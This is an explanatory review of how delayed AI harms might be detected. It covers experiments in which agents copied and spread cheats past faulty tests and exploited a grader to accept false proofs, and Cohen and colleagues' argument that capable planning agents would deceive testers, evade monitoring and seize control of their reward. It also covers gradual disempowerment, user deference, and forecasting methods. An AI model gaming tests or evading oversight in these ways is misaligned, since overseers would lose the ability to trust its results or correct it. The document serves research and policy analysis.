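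Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission. The experiments support this, because agents copied the same code more often when the file labelled it as accepted. But the file also showed agents the only way to pass a test that legitimate code couldn't pass, which may be why so many copied rejected cheats.

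Vaid also linked 256 agents in a network, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that cheated. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. When some honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

Several of the results are more reassuring:

- Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of agents who had not seen one). When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared with the old conversation.
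- On a second problem in the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Whether cheating spreads at all may depend heavily on the task.
- Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this may not hold elsewhere.

Restarting agents with a clean record therefore looks like an easy and useful precaution, although it wouldn't help if the cheat were still in a shared file. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in real work.

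AI agents can start cheating without anyone planting the first cheat, as happened in a Google DeepMind experiment. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems at 11:18. By 12:15 they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the method for exploiting it spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had got the grader to accept false solutions to the other 34. A tester who stopped watching after 55 minutes would have seen only honest work. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fake proofs and warning others, but the technology site tbreak reports that they could not stop the cheating.

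Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, draws the general lesson that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. (A later section covers incidents with deployed agents that came to light late.)

### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

None of this drift needed a plan. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, are worried about agents that do have one. The article appeared in *Science*, and its other authors are Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, meaning algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period. Michael Cohen explained the reasoning more fully in an interview for the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. Put together, the argument goes roughly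 like this:

1. Developers may build an agent that plans over long periods far better than people do.
2. They will give it an objective, such as collecting as much reward as possible, and people will be able to withhold the reward or switch the agent off.
3. Over a long enough period, the agent can collect more reward by taking control of the reward than by depending on people to provide it. It therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance.
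4. To learn whether it would take such a chance, testers must either give it a real one or fake one.
5. If the chance is real, the agent might succeed, so the test is dangerous.
6. If the chance is fake and the agent can tell, it will behave well, because passing the test is how it gets released. A safe agent would also behave well, so the test is uninformative.

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent of this kind.

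A fake chance to misbehave works as a test on an agent that cannot tell it is fake. Cohen expects that an agent will eventually be able to tell, and that years of successful tests on weaker agents will then be irrelevant. An agent might also pass without recognising the test. If its best plan is to be useful for a year while it gains passwords and trust before doing harm, it will also be useful during a one-week test.

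Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a dangerous agent always misbehaves in a test unless it recognises the test. If a dangerous agent never recognises tests, a pass proves that the agent is safe. If it recognises them 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 9.1%. Passing 20 tests would lower it to about 1.3%, provided that the agent recognises each test independently of the others. If the tests all share the same clue, so that the agent recognises either all of them or none, the chance stays at 9.1% however many it passes.

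The argument depends most on its third step. Cohen defends this step with his earlier work, which assumes that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person, weighs the value of new information sensibly, can't rule out that tampering with its reward would be worthwhile, and can experiment without losing much. It also has to be possible for the agent to win. He stresses that some long-term planners would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says that nobody knows how to make one reliably.

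Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate how much computing power and what training would produce them, and ban development above that level. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt. He admitted the ban would cover some harmless systems, and said governments should relax it as the science improves.

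Some AI designs try to avoid the problem. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and whose objective covers only the reward it gets before the door opens, so it has nothing to gain from long-term plans. This setup would be inconvenient for most businesses. Bengio and others have since proposed, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a "Scientist AI" that would not act as an agent.

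### Replies to the argument

One reply is that present models don't have long-term plans. Cohen himself said in 2024 that chatbots were weak examples because their strength came mainly from imitating human text. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites a test in which agents failed to behave consistently over long periods, and an agent that loses track of its business is unlikely to carry out a secret plan for a year.

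This is a good reason not to be alarmed by the models of 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't refute an argument about more capable ones, and it is getting weaker. Developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since then, and the newer models in the hedge-fund experiment held their goal for 30 steps under pressure. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to stick to a goal currently limits the risk of deception, so a developer who fixes this drift also removes a safeguard.

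Another reply is that a plan to escape control would leave evidence, because the agent must first take steps such as obtaining passwords, moving money or interfering with its monitors, and developers can log every action. The DeepMind case suggests that other agents might also report it. Such monitoring probably works well against an agent that is clumsy or not much cleverer than its overseers, but less well if each step has an ordinary explanation, as asking for a password usually does. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own, which would at least limit how many steps an agent could take before a person checked its actions.

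Testers can also run longer tests or compress time. Agents work fast, so a tester can observe 1,000 hand-overs in days. This works very well for detecting drift, except where the drift depends on real customers or real events, which nobody can speed up. It is only a partial solution for planned harm, because the agent can wait longer than the test, and mistakes in a simulated year may reveal to the agent that it is in a simulation. Waiting is also risky for the agent. Developers often replace models within months, so an agent that planned to behave for two years might be replaced before it could act.

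How much all this matters now depends partly on whether models can recognise tests. Testers reported in 2026 that frontier models often mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. GPT-6 Astra did so in about half of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. That is a bad sign for the sixth step, but it doesn't show that the models would behave differently if they thought the situation was real. It also doesn't show that they can tell tests from real work, because a model might suspect a test in both. To check whether a model can tell them apart, developers would have to compare how often it voices the suspicion in tests and in ordinary use.

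Test results can also mislead for a simpler reason. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests. A model can cheat without planning beyond its next score.

### Whether early behaviour predicts late behaviour

Nobody knows yet how well an agent's first days predict its later conduct. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, found that a single pass-or-fail check at the end is less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers are turning to checks on individual steps. It lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

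Researchers could learn much about whether drift can be predicted from early behaviour by running 60 copies of a simulated town for three months, recording a forecast for each after one week, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than a guess based only on which model the agents use. In Emergence World, for example, knowing that a town ran on Grok might have been enough to predict its collapse. If none of the 60 copies collapsed, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 5%.

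Researchers can also save everything on day seven and run the rest many times, which they could never do with children or the ozone layer. If 20 continuations from the same day all end in much the same way, the outcome was already settled, and a good enough early indicator might exist. If ten collapse and ten thrive, no measurement taken on day seven could have predicted which outcome would occur. Researchers could also plant a small error on the first day in a randomly chosen half of the runs to measure how much of the later trouble such errors cause. Outside inputs, such as live news, would have to be the same in every run.

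Testing for planned harm needs a different experiment. One team could train some weak agents to behave well for 500 tasks and then do something harmless but forbidden. A second team, without being told which agents these were, would try to identify them from their first 50 tasks. If the second team failed, it would be hard to trust similar tests of a more capable agent. Success would be less informative, because Cohen's objection would still apply. The method might work only on agents that can't tell they are being tested.

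## Society-wide change when nobody is left unexposed

Researchers can't rerun a country's history as they can a simulated town's. Once almost everyone in a country uses AI, or deals with people and organisations that do, no unexposed group is left for comparison. Robert Kehoe's lead studies also lacked an unexposed group. This problem matters more if, as several researchers argue, slow changes across a whole society could add up to a catastrophe.

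### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

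Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made people distrust the news and each other. Criminals break into badly secured household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

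Someone counting disasters in this story might see no trend until the blackout. The ability to recover has declined, but that is hard to observe while nothing goes wrong. A better measure might be how long services take to return after small failures.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the pandemic is evidence for both sides, because it spread everywhere and most societies recovered. To the objection that nobody can track so many small disruptions, she answers that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing data, as financial regulators do. Her answer explains why monitoring would be useful, but doesn't show that it would work. She leaves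 the task of locating the critical thresholds to later research.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does this work instead, the government has less reason to care what people want. This scenario does not require a final shock, or any AI system to disobey its owner.

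Their best real example is the "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, which supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, although it also continued to tax its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its neighbours. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government more than it depends on them.

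Conditions might also look good for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows and people may get richer while they decide less and less. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do all the work. If that model is right, rising wages in the early years would be very weak evidence that workers are safe.

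Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for people to ask trustworthy AI systems where these changes are heading, because each system could do what its owner asks while the companies and governments that own most of the systems drift away from what people want.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each step in an argument like this needs its own evidence. People are clearly handing more work to AI. It is much less clear that this will make governments ignore them, and even less clear that people could never reverse it.

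### The objection that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He says Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both treat technology as the driver of change and the public as onlookers. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas in real societies harm also provokes reactions that limit it.

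Jedlička gives historical examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind because many of the workers whom AI displaces will be skilled professionals who are good at organising. People whose jobs depend on AI, or who are attached to AI companions, may take the opposite side. He therefore expects serious conflict instead of a smooth decline.

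He also doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and have different effects in each. Predictions can also change what happens. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins it, and a widespread belief that AI will disempower people could lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point where such expectations become strong enough to redirect the development of AI.

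Much of Jedlička's critique is persuasive, especially the point about uneven adoption. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes its outcome as global and permanent, with little discussion of how it would differ between countries. But Jedlička goes slightly too far in claiming that the paper considers only reinforcing feedback. It also discusses regulation, protest and cultural resistance, and argues that each could weaken too.

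His examples are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had more success, but a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which employers no longer need workers and automated police can stop a protest before it grows. If they are right, resistance would be most effective early, so it would be important to detect the problem while people still had leverage.

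The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Jedlička accepts that some countries could become disempowered, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an earlier essay defending the argument, criticises some researchers for accepting its economic part but avoiding its implications for states and culture. That criticism doesn't apply to Jedlička, who engages with all three.

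### Choosing indicators of lost influence

Researchers have to define a loss of influence before they can measure it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. The ability to reset those goals is crucial. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegating decisions is not enough to permanently disempower people, since they may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement.

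By this standard, the amount of AI use is a poor indicator. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code, which wouldn't necessarily disempower them. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted measures exist. They model decisions in terms of coalitions. A practical test in that spirit would be whether a group of only people could still force a change through.

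The baseline is also disputed. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions serve people fairly well. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that if this claim is inaccurate, everything built on it needs to be re-examined. A researcher who overestimated how much say people had in 2020 could blame AI for a problem that already existed.

Labour's share of American GDP has been about 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A fall would not by itself show that workers had lost influence. If AI doubled an economy's output from 100 units to 200 and workers' income rose from 60 to 80, their share would fall from 60% to 40%, but they would be a third better off. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as companies facing less competition.

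A fall in labour's share of GDP would be more worrying if it was largest in the industries where AI had taken over the most work, and if workers there could no longer win concessions by threatening to leave or strike. It would also be more worrying if the government came to rely much less on taxes from wages. A stable share would not be fully reassuring, since the pay of a few very highly paid people at AI companies could keep the share up while most workers lost ground. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital.

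Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends, without human supervision. A simple count of decisions would be misleading because computers already make enormous numbers of trivial ones, such as which emails are spam. Researchers would have to give more weight to high-stakes decisions, such as who gets a loan or goes to prison.

They would also have to check whether people were really reviewing the AI's recommendations. A clerk who approves 200 an hour isn't really reviewing them. But a clerk may almost never disagree with the AI because it is almost always right, so an employer could test the review by inserting some recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the clerk catches.

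An increase in AI decisions that nobody reviews would count as a loss of human influence if people could no longer go back to making those decisions themselves. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes has lost little if its staff could do the job again next week, but a tax office that has dismissed everyone who understands the rules may need years to take its work back. Inspectors could ask each organisation to run an important task without AI from time to time, and record how long it takes and what it costs.

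### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

Researchers can look at what people ask AI for signs that they are deferring to it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. The team came from Anthropic and two academic groups, and two members had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

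The team looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not really theirs, or doing things that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, people asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic interest, apparently sent them, and came back for the next one. The team did not treat deference alone as harm, because patients reasonably defer to doctors, and someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not control of their life.

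Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of all conversations, the person showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". The 0.018% figure is probably an undercount, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and say so.

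Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by rating more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They could not attribute the rise to any one cause. People were discussing more personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released new models around the time of the sharp increase, but the rise took several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

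The rate of worrying conversations may also have risen because different people were giving ratings. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about mistakes. A better model prevents half of the mistakes, which removes 200 complaints and leaves 30 worrying conversations out of 800. The rate rises from 3% to 3.75%, although no more people are deferring to the AI than before.

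The AI ratings are also fairly rough. They came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. User approval would not have worked as a warning, because conversations with moderate or severe risks got more thumbs up than average, and so did those in which people seemed to have already adopted false beliefs.

The study could not follow the same people across conversations, which researchers would need to do to see deference grow. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system limited to giving advice gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, which a test of single answers at launch would miss.

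Less checking isn't always a loss, however. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a user checks half of its answers, about five errors in every 100 answers get through. If the AI improves until it is wrong 1% of the time and the user stops checking, about one gets through. But the user has lost influence if they would no longer notice the advice getting worse. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a few wrong answers about harmless matters, early on and again a year later.

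### Comparing places that adopted AI at different speeds

Even a good indicator would not show that AI caused the change. But because people start using AI at different times and in different amounts, researchers can compare early adopters with late ones, or check for a dose-response relation across regions or occupations.

Suppose that researchers score civic participation out of 100 in two regions. In the first, everyone starts using AI and the score falls by 4 points. In the second, half of the people do and it falls by 2. The simple difference is 2 points, but that is only the effect of going from half exposure to full exposure. If the effect is proportional to exposure and nothing else differs between the regions, then

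effect of full exposure = difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 points

A third region would provide a check. If a quarter of its people use AI, its score should fall by 1 point.

The table shows what this formula gives when other things are going on.

| What is happening | Fall, fully exposed region | Fall, half-exposed region | Estimated effect of AI | True effect of full exposure |
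|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A recession costs both regions 1 point | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A factory closure costs the first region 1 point | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Half exposure does three-quarters of the damage | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Spillovers make the second region in effect 75% exposed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| AI is harmless, but the first region was already declining faster | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
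| AI also costs every region 3 points through national politics | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |

A shock that hits both regions equally, like the recession, doesn't affect the estimate, but the factory closure does, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the error. The error grows as AI spreads. If 90% of people in the second region use AI, the gap in exposure is only 0.1, and a closure that causes a 1-point drop shifts the estimate by 10 points. Such comparisons therefore work best while adoption is still very uneven.

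A curved dose-response relation can mislead researchers too, as it did with lead, where the first few micrograms did the most harm. Spillovers have a similar effect, because people in the second region read the same AI-written articles and deal with the same automated companies, even if they never open a chatbot. Spillovers can even make a harm look like a benefit. Suppose a company adopts AI, wins customers and hires five people, while its rivals lose eight jobs. The company has done better than its rivals by 13 jobs, but there are three fewer jobs overall.

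Because of self-selection, the people and places that adopt AI early already differ from the rest. For example, a region might adopt it because its industries are in trouble. Researchers can check whether regions were on similar paths before AI arrived, but only if records from that time exist. Holdout groups chosen at random in advance, which the next section covers, avoid this problem.

The last row of the table describes the most serious difficulty for the scenarios in this section. Comparing regions removes any effect they share, including harm that AI does to all of them through national laws, elections or media. Researchers could compare countries instead, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways. Researchers could also look for a distinctive pattern of changes, as scientists did with ozone, but they would first have to work out what pattern AI should produce.

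Harms that build up over time can also be missed when early adopters serve as the comparison group for late adopters. Suppose everyone who uses AI loses a point a year, and early adopters start in 2024 and late adopters in 2027. Until 2027, the late adopters are a good comparison group because they are losing nothing. After that, both groups lose a point a year, so a researcher who compared the late adopters with the early ones would see no difference in their yearly decline and might conclude that adopting AI had done nothing.

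### Outages and bans

Outages are useful because their timing usually has nothing to do with how users are doing. If a popular AI service fails for six hours on a Tuesday, researchers can compare its customers' work that day with their work on other Tuesdays and with the work of people who use a different service. The difference shows how much the customers depended on the service that day. It reveals little about accumulated damage, because people won't recover in six hours from habits they formed over years. But if people lost an hour of work to an outage in 2026 and a whole day to one of the same length in 2029, that would show they had become more dependent.

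Bans last longer, so slower effects have time to reverse. If people recovered where AI was banned but not elsewhere, that would be good evidence that AI had been doing harm, much as the fall in blood lead was evidence against leaded petrol. If nobody recovered, AI might have been harmless, people might have kept using it secretly, or the damage might have been permanent. Governments also tend to ban things during scandals or unrest, which could affect the outcome. A ban that applied only to under-16s would allow a neater comparison between people just below and just above that age, although those under 16 could probably still use a friend's account.

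## Baselines, early indicators and comparison groups for AI

Five things helped to expose the harm from leaded petrol and CFCs, and each has a rough counterpart for AI. One was a change in dose, which for AI can come from outages and bans that change how much people use it.

| What helped | Lead or ozone | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline from before exposure | Old ice and bones, ozone readings from 1956 | Surveys, exam results and work records from before people used AI |
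| A record independent of the producer | Patterson's laboratory, the Halley station | Long-running studies by universities or statistics offices |
| Raw data that somebody kept | NASA's original satellite measurements | Stored conversations and old models |
| A measurable dose | Lead in blood, chlorine in the stratosphere | Hours of use, or how often a model behaves in a certain way |
| A change in dose | The phase-out of leaded petrol | People who stop using AI, start using it or switch models |

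### Where the AI counterparts fall short

Researchers studying AI's effects depend on earlier surveys for past baselines. Patterson could measure lead in people who had died thousands of years earlier, but nobody can go back and measure how lonely someone was in 2021. The surveys contain plenty of data on loneliness but very little on, say, how often people checked advice before acting on it. For a new product, such as an always-on agent, researchers can get a baseline by surveying future users before its release. But most of those people will already use chatbots, so the baseline will include any harm that chatbots have done.

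AI companies hold most of the records of what their systems said and to whom, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure ozone without a chemical company's help. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how relying on company data complicates safety comparisons of self-driving cars. American crash reports don't include how far the cars drove, so a company with more cars on the road may report more crashes even if its cars are safer. One study was able to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles because it had the company's mileage data, but Waymo has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think such studies can be valid if the company is open about its methods and others can repeat the work. Counts of chatbot complaints are similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the product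 and how much.

NASA could reprocess its measurements because it had kept them. A company that kept every conversation could likewise search them in 2030 for a harm nobody had thought of in 2026. But conversations contain people's secrets, and Li and colleagues warn that looking for slow harms must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. A company could protect privacy by keeping only a score for each conversation, but then it couldn't re-score them if the definition of harm changed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full records for some thousands of paid volunteers and delete most of the rest. Companies can store old models more easily than conversations, and rerun them later on the same prompts.

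The dose is harder to define, because AI has no single substance to measure. An hour spent fixing code and an hour spent hearing from a chatbot that your friends don't understand you look the same in a log of hours. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of dose for each suspected harm, such as how often a model agrees with a user without good reason. A higher dose doesn't always have a larger effect. In the UK trial of warm chatbots, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The same dose may also have a different effect next year, because companies replace models within months and users learn what to ask and what to ignore.

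Varying how much people use AI is more promising. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. Unlike most of the trials covered earlier, this one had a group that used almost no AI, so it could detect harm that all chatbots cause. However, people knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to do them good. The trial could also detect only effects that reverse within two weeks, and damage that took years to build up might not.

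Comparison groups that work without AI may become harder to recruit. METR (2026) reported that its new experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers was giving unreliable results, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so their absence would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. If people come to depend more on AI, those who agree to work without it will become less typical.

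### Comparisons with persistent chemicals and social media

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on AI policy, compares AI to PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. It recounts how toxicologists at DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

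The essay is most useful on small doses. Regulators often have good data only on large doses and have to make assumptions about the effects of smaller ones. Suppose that using an AI companion for four hours a day seriously harms 1% of people. If harm is proportional to dose, 15 minutes a day harms one person in 1,600, or more than 300,000 people among 500 million light users. If there is a safe threshold at one hour, 15 minutes a day harms nobody. Both assumptions fit the same data on heavy users. The essay therefore recommends separating the scientific job of estimating a risk from the political job of deciding whether to accept it, because someone who does both can choose the assumption that gives the answer they want.

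The essay concedes that the number of chemicals is limited, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small change can make a model more dangerous. Another difference is that people get no benefit from PFAS in tap water, so less is always better. AI is more like a medicine, because people get help and company from the same conversations that may be harming them, and cutting back could leave them worse off.

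Li and colleagues prefer the comparison with social media. AI systems and social media platforms both observe what users do, infer what they want and adapt to it, and users then respond to what they get. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who got approval online for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. In another, the link between social media use and momentary wellbeing was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest, differences that an average would have hidden.

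A social media feed mostly chooses among existing posts, but a chatbot can write a new argument to answer a user's latest objection. It may also remember the exchange the next day, and use what it learned from a question about work when the user asks about their marriage. Li and colleagues hypothesize that these abilities make the feedback stronger. Harm would also be harder for outsiders to see, because anyone can read a public post but usually only the user and the company can read a chat.

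Research on social media is more useful than research on chemicals for designing studies of AI, because social media researchers have already had to deal with feedback, mixed effects and people who choose how much they are exposed. Research on chemicals is more useful for understanding what happens when producers hold the evidence, and how much conclusions can depend on an assumption about small doses. Neither is a good guide to how large the harm from AI will be.

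### Forecasting from an early indicator

An early indicator is a quantity that changes soon after exposure and helps to predict a later outcome. If it works, nobody has to wait years for the outcome itself. There are three steps:

1. Measure how much the system changes the indicator. Suppose a month-long trial finds that a companion raises users' reliance on it for emotional support by 0.3 standard deviations.
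2. Use past data to learn how the indicator relates to the outcome. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of reliance has gone with a fall of 0.2 points in life satisfaction a year later, on a 10-point scale.
3. Multiply the two.

forecast = 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06 points

The forecast fails if the system also affects people by a route other than reliance. Suppose the companion keeps people up late, and the lost sleep does a further 0.1 points of harm without changing their reliance. The true effect is then −0.16, and the forecast leaves out most of the harm. If the companion instead helps people with their work and this adds 0.1 points, the true effect is +0.04, and a company that trusted the forecast would withdraw a beneficial product.

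The second step can also go wrong. If half of the link in the past data exists because people who were already becoming unhappy turned to chatbots, the true effect through reliance is only −0.03.

The forecast can even have the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this could happen when a company uses engagement to predict whether customers will stay. Suppose a change makes 900 users spend ten more minutes a day on a service, but they would all have stayed anyway. Another 100 users, who were already thinking of leaving, spend five minutes less, and 20 of them quit. Average use rises by 8.5 minutes a day, but the company loses 2% of its customers.

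### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long used quick measures such as tumour size in place of survival, and Ross Prentice set out a formal condition for doing this in 1989. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea by combining several early indicators into one prediction. Most current work on forecasting long-term effects from short experiments grew out of this method, which first circulated in 2019.

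It uses two sets of data. The experiment records who got the treatment and what happened to the early indicators, but it ends before the outcome. An older data set records the indicators and the outcome, and doesn't need to say who got the treatment. From the older data, researchers work out

surrogate index = expected outcome, given a person's early indicators and starting characteristics

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. This gives the right answer under three assumptions:

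- Unconfoundedness. Among people with the same starting characteristics, who got the treatment is as good as random. A randomised trial guarantees this.
- Surrogacy. The indicators capture everything the treatment does to the outcome, and nothing unmeasured affects both the indicators and the outcome.
- Comparability. The same indicators predict the same outcome in both sets of data. This is doubtful for AI when the older data come from people who used a different model.

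Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this result from the early months alone, using records from 13,725 people in three other places as the older data. The table compares their predictions with a simple forecast that assumes the early effect on employment will last.

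| Data used | Simple forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the simple forecast was much too high because the programme's effect later faded, but the index was nearly right. After three months, however, the index was wrong by a factor of six, further from the truth than the simple forecast. Its standard error was only 0.3 points, so it would have looked reliable to a decision-maker.

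The researchers knew that 18 months was long enough only because they had nine years of data. Without the long-term outcome, no test can show whether the three assumptions hold. Analysts can still bound the error in the forecast by arguing how large the effects outside the indicators could be. If they are confident that those effects change life satisfaction by no more than 0.1 points, the forecast of −0.06 becomes a range from −0.16 to +0.04, which doesn't settle whether the companion does harm.

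Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indicators that have predicted long-term outcomes in several studies. This could work for AI if the library focuses on indicators about people rather than models. For instance, how well losing touch with friends predicts later depression may not depend much on which chatbot someone was using. One candidate is time spent with other people. Zhang and colleagues linked less of it to lower wellbeing, but it can't be used to forecast wellbeing until somebody measures the two at different times.

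Newer papers try to relax the assumptions or find better indicators. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with unmeasured factors that affect both the indicators and the outcome. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) looks at what a company can learn about long-term effects from its past experiments. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) considers using an AI model's predictions as the indicator, such as a prediction of heart disease from an electrical recording of the heart. It warns that an accurate predictor can still be a bad surrogate. A drug might change the recording, and so the prediction, without helping the heart.

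### What online platforms have found

Online companies have the most experience of predicting long-term effects on users. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. The experts agreed that a change that looks good at first seldom turns out to be bad. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that the benefit of running more experiments in the time saved outweighs the loss of reliability.

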